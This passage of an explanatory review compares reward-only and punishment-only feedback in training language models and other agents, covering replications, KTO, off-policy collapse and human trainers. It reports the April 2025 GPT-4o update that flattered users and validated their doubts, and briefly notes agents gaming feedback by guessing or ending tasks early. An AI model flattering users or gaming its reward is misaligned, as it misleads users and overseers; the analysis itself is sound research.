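| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

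With a single attempt, positive-only and negative-only training both came close to the methods that used both kinds of feedback. With 256 attempts, positive-only training did worse than the original model on every test, while negative-only training preserved or improved the original model's result. Some of these gaps amount to only a few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 43.3% and 53.3% is three problems. The consistent pattern across the tests is better evidence than any single figure.

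The two one-sided goals are mathematically the same, because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Both methods would change the model identically if it could average over every possible answer at every step, but in practice it learns from a limited sample. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with a probability of 50%, and the model never makes a mistake. Negative-only training changes nothing. In positive-only training with the update above, a reward for whichever solution the model happens to produce raises that solution's probability to 73%. The model is then more likely to produce it again and be rewarded again, so one solution tends to crowd out the other although both are correct.

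Zhu and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in training. Positive-only training quickly reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, while negative-only training kept it near its original level. They also explain why punishing a whole wrong answer needn't destroy the grammar it contains. If a token has a probability of 99%, one punishment with the update above lowers it to only about 98.98% when there is a single alternative. (Their own formula multiplies each change by the token's probability as well, so the step sizes differ but the directions are the same.)

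Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason at length first. They used the direct mode. After negative-only training, the model solved 94.0% of MATH problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it could already reach in its reasoning mode. Positive-only training did not improve the model's results and made some worse. Negative feedback was evidently enough to bring out an ability the model already had, which is a different task from teaching it a new one.

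The negative-only version used no penalty for leaving a reference policy, and the researchers report that it worked better without one. This seems to conflict with the result of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, but other features of the training limited the damage. The wrong answers came from the model's own recent attempts, and the algorithm stopped lowering a punished token's probability once it had fallen by a fifth since the batch began. Even so, performance declined noticeably when negative-only training continued for hundreds of steps. The weighted version did not decline this way, so a small amount of positive feedback may partly substitute for a reference policy.

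### Replications, objections and follow-ups

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with a different set of maths problems and three starting models. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Starting model | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in maths | Improved, but less than with both signs | Improved, but less than with both signs |
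| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Dropped sharply, then recovered as it learned to guess answers without reasoning | Fluctuated without steady progress and eventually produced garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | Got worse | Got worse |

Only the maths model, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, did about as well with 32 attempts when trained on wrong answers alone as it did with two-sided training. Tang and colleagues conclude that the original finding holds only for certain models. The garbled text is consistent with the arithmetic above. Punishment keeps moving probability away from likely tokens, and if enough of that probability ends up on irrelevant ones, the model writes nonsense.

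The weighted method performed better. On all three models, its average across five reasoning tests was about one point higher than that of DAPO, a standard two-sided method (37.4 against 36.3, 45.3 against 44.1, and 60.9 against 60.1). The gain is modest relative to the reported margins of 0.5 to 0.8 points, but it appears on every model. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on the maths model, counting each reward half as much as each punishment gave the best results on new problems. Higher weights on rewards sped up progress on the training problems but reduced variety, and higher weights on punishments had the opposite effects. They also found that punishing likely tokens kept the model's choices varied while punishing unlikely ones narrowed them, as in the table with actions A to D.

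*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes another problem with negative feedback, in search agents, which are language models that look up information over several turns before they answer. A wrong final answer counted against every step of the attempt, so training also punished many steps that were probably correct. Negative signals outweighed positive ones almost throughout training, and the agents' language deteriorated. The paper attributes this to a lack of positive signals to keep the language coherent. The deterioration could also have partly caused the imbalance, since an agent that writes badly fails more often and so receives more punishment.

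Training can also collapse when a model learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that an early warning of this collapse was a punished token that had become less than a ten-thousandth as likely under the current model as under the older one. Ignoring only those tokens did not prevent the collapse. The paper traces it to the text after them, because the model was still learning from the rest of an answer whose beginning it was now very unlikely to write.

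For old answers, some researchers therefore recommend the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' weighting. A method called AsymRE subtracts an extra amount from the baseline, the score an answer must beat to count as good, so successes count for more and failures for less. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) traces this weighting to the intuition that learning should prioritise positive samples. A model gains most from punishment for mistakes it would still make, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) justifies the weighting on the grounds that failures from a different policy are not particularly worth learning from.

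It also matters which mistakes a model is trained on. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Punishing an implausible error changes little because the model was unlikely to make it anyway, as with action D in the example.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends negative-only training on principle. It argues that specifying what to avoid is more efficient because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers vary continuously with context. This may hold for a short list of prohibitions, but it is doubtful for a maths problem, which has one correct result and endless wrong ones. The paper's stronger argument is that a pretrained model already favours plausible answers, so ruling out its mistakes leaves mostly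 good ones. That argument depends on the model's earlier training, and the results of Tang and colleagues also vary with that training.

Whether positive or negative feedback should come first may also depend on earlier training. For language models, Zhu and colleagues suggest negative-only training as a possible warm-up before ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues observed the reverse order in a navigation agent that generated its own feedback. It learned mostly from positive examples early on, and negative feedback became the main source of correction as it improved. A language model starts with sensible alternatives that become more likely when a bad answer is punished, whereas a new navigation agent still has to find some.

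### Thumbs up and thumbs down

So far the labels have come mostly from programs and learned models, but chatbot users also supply them by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Many training methods, including the widely used DPO, can't use these labels because they require pairs of answers to the same question, marked to show which one a person preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative that requires only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer.

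KTO first measures how far training has changed the model's view of an answer:

r = ln(current probability of the answer / its probability under the reference model)

It then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training tries to maximise

desirable answer: λ_D × σ(β(r − z))

undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β(z − r))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1, β sets how quickly it flattens, and the two λ values set the weight of each label. The shape comes from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

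The flattening stops punishment from growing without limit. For an undesirable answer of 100 tokens, with β at its usual value of 0.1 and z at zero, the answer's effect on the model's updates falls to less than a fifth of its initial strength once training has made each token about a quarter less likely. The flattening also gives some protection against mistaken labels. If someone marks a terrible answer as desirable, the model soon assigns it such a low probability that KTO nearly ignores it, but KTO can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

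In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on a model with seven billion parameters when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, leaving as few as one for every ten undesirable ones. To compensate, they raised the weight of each remaining desirable answer to 13.33, so in total the desirable answers still counted for a third more than the undesirable ones. The test shows that a small number of positive examples can be enough if each one counts for more, but it doesn't show that the model could do without positive feedback.

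In another experiment, the data stayed balanced and only the weight on desirable answers changed. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight on desirable answers | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both, and weighting either kind of answer much more heavily made results worse. On a coding test, scores varied by less than three points and showed no clear pattern. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, with more weight on undesirable ones where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language. Zhu and Tang each favoured punishment for maths instead, but their models learned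 from mistakes they made during training, while KTO learned from a fixed set of answers.

The researchers created most of the labels in these experiments by splitting existing pairs of answers and calling the preferred one desirable, rather than by collecting real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. To check that KTO didn't depend on the pairing, they kept only one answer per question, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO-trained model's replies still beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO with all the data, a gap within the margins of error. The approach has since spread to other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to language models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

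Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that the update had added the ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

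The ratings included both positive and negative feedback, so the episode is not evidence against reward-focused feedback. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. If people approve of flattery and mark down honest disagreement, punishment alone would teach sycophancy too. More ratings would not average out this shared bias, though they would average out the random trainer errors in SABL's model. OpenAI's small trial with users had the same weakness. The people who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

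### Applying the results to live trainers

Punishment teaches well when the agent's next choice is likely to be good, so in interactive shaping, a punishment-focused trainer should have more success refining a capable agent than teaching a new one from scratch. A designer can give the agent a reference policy to stay close to, such as its behaviour before the session. This matters most if the agent stores the trainer's signals and learns from them repeatedly, because each punishment then affects its learning many times.

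Designers can probably borrow the weighting as well. Trainers tend to give more rewards than punishments, and a designer could give each reward less weight without asking trainers to change how they teach. Designers would have to find the best ratio by testing with people, since the studies above disagree about it. The weighting also suits only learners that use feedback to adjust the policy directly. For SABL, a lower weight on rewards would mean that the trainer's rewards are less reliable than her punishments, which may be false.

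The amount of feedback is much harder to carry over to human trainers. In one batch, Zhu and colleagues' model made 8,192 attempts at maths problems, and a program checked them all. The people who trained the robot frog in the maze saw at most 450 moves. A method that needs thousands of punishments to rule out bad answers one by one may therefore be useless to a human trainer, even if it eventually works. People also make mistakes and press keys late, unlike a program that checks a final answer. Variety may also be less useful, because a maths model can make 256 attempts and keep the correct one, but a robot carrying a glass gets only one attempt.

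These experiments also don't test the main hazards of tasks with many steps. The maths models received feedback only once per answer, so they couldn't collect extra reward by repeating actions or avoid punishment by ending early. Negative-only training did well in these experiments, but a robot trained that way might still learn to end its task as soon as possible to avoid further punishment.

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), an older study, comes closer to live teaching. People gave an agent instructions in a game and judged its actions as it acted. When the researchers discarded the negative feedback before training, the agent learned more slowly, and over time people gave it less praise and more criticism than versions that learned from both kinds of feedback. Because the players could still criticise the agent and didn't know that their criticism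 had no effect, the experiment shows what a learner loses by ignoring punishment, but not how people would teach if they could only reward.

Some systems read feedback from a trainer's brain activity, usually by detecting the signal that appears when she notices a mistake. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, reports that most of these systems use only negative feedback and treat the absence of an error signal as approval or as no feedback. The survey notes that leaving out positive feedback avoids positive circuits but limits what trainers can express. Whether a positive brain signal would improve learning was still an open question in 2021. Negative-only systems are well suited to testing punishment-only feedback with live trainers, because the equipment enforces the strategy and trainers don't have to remember to follow it.
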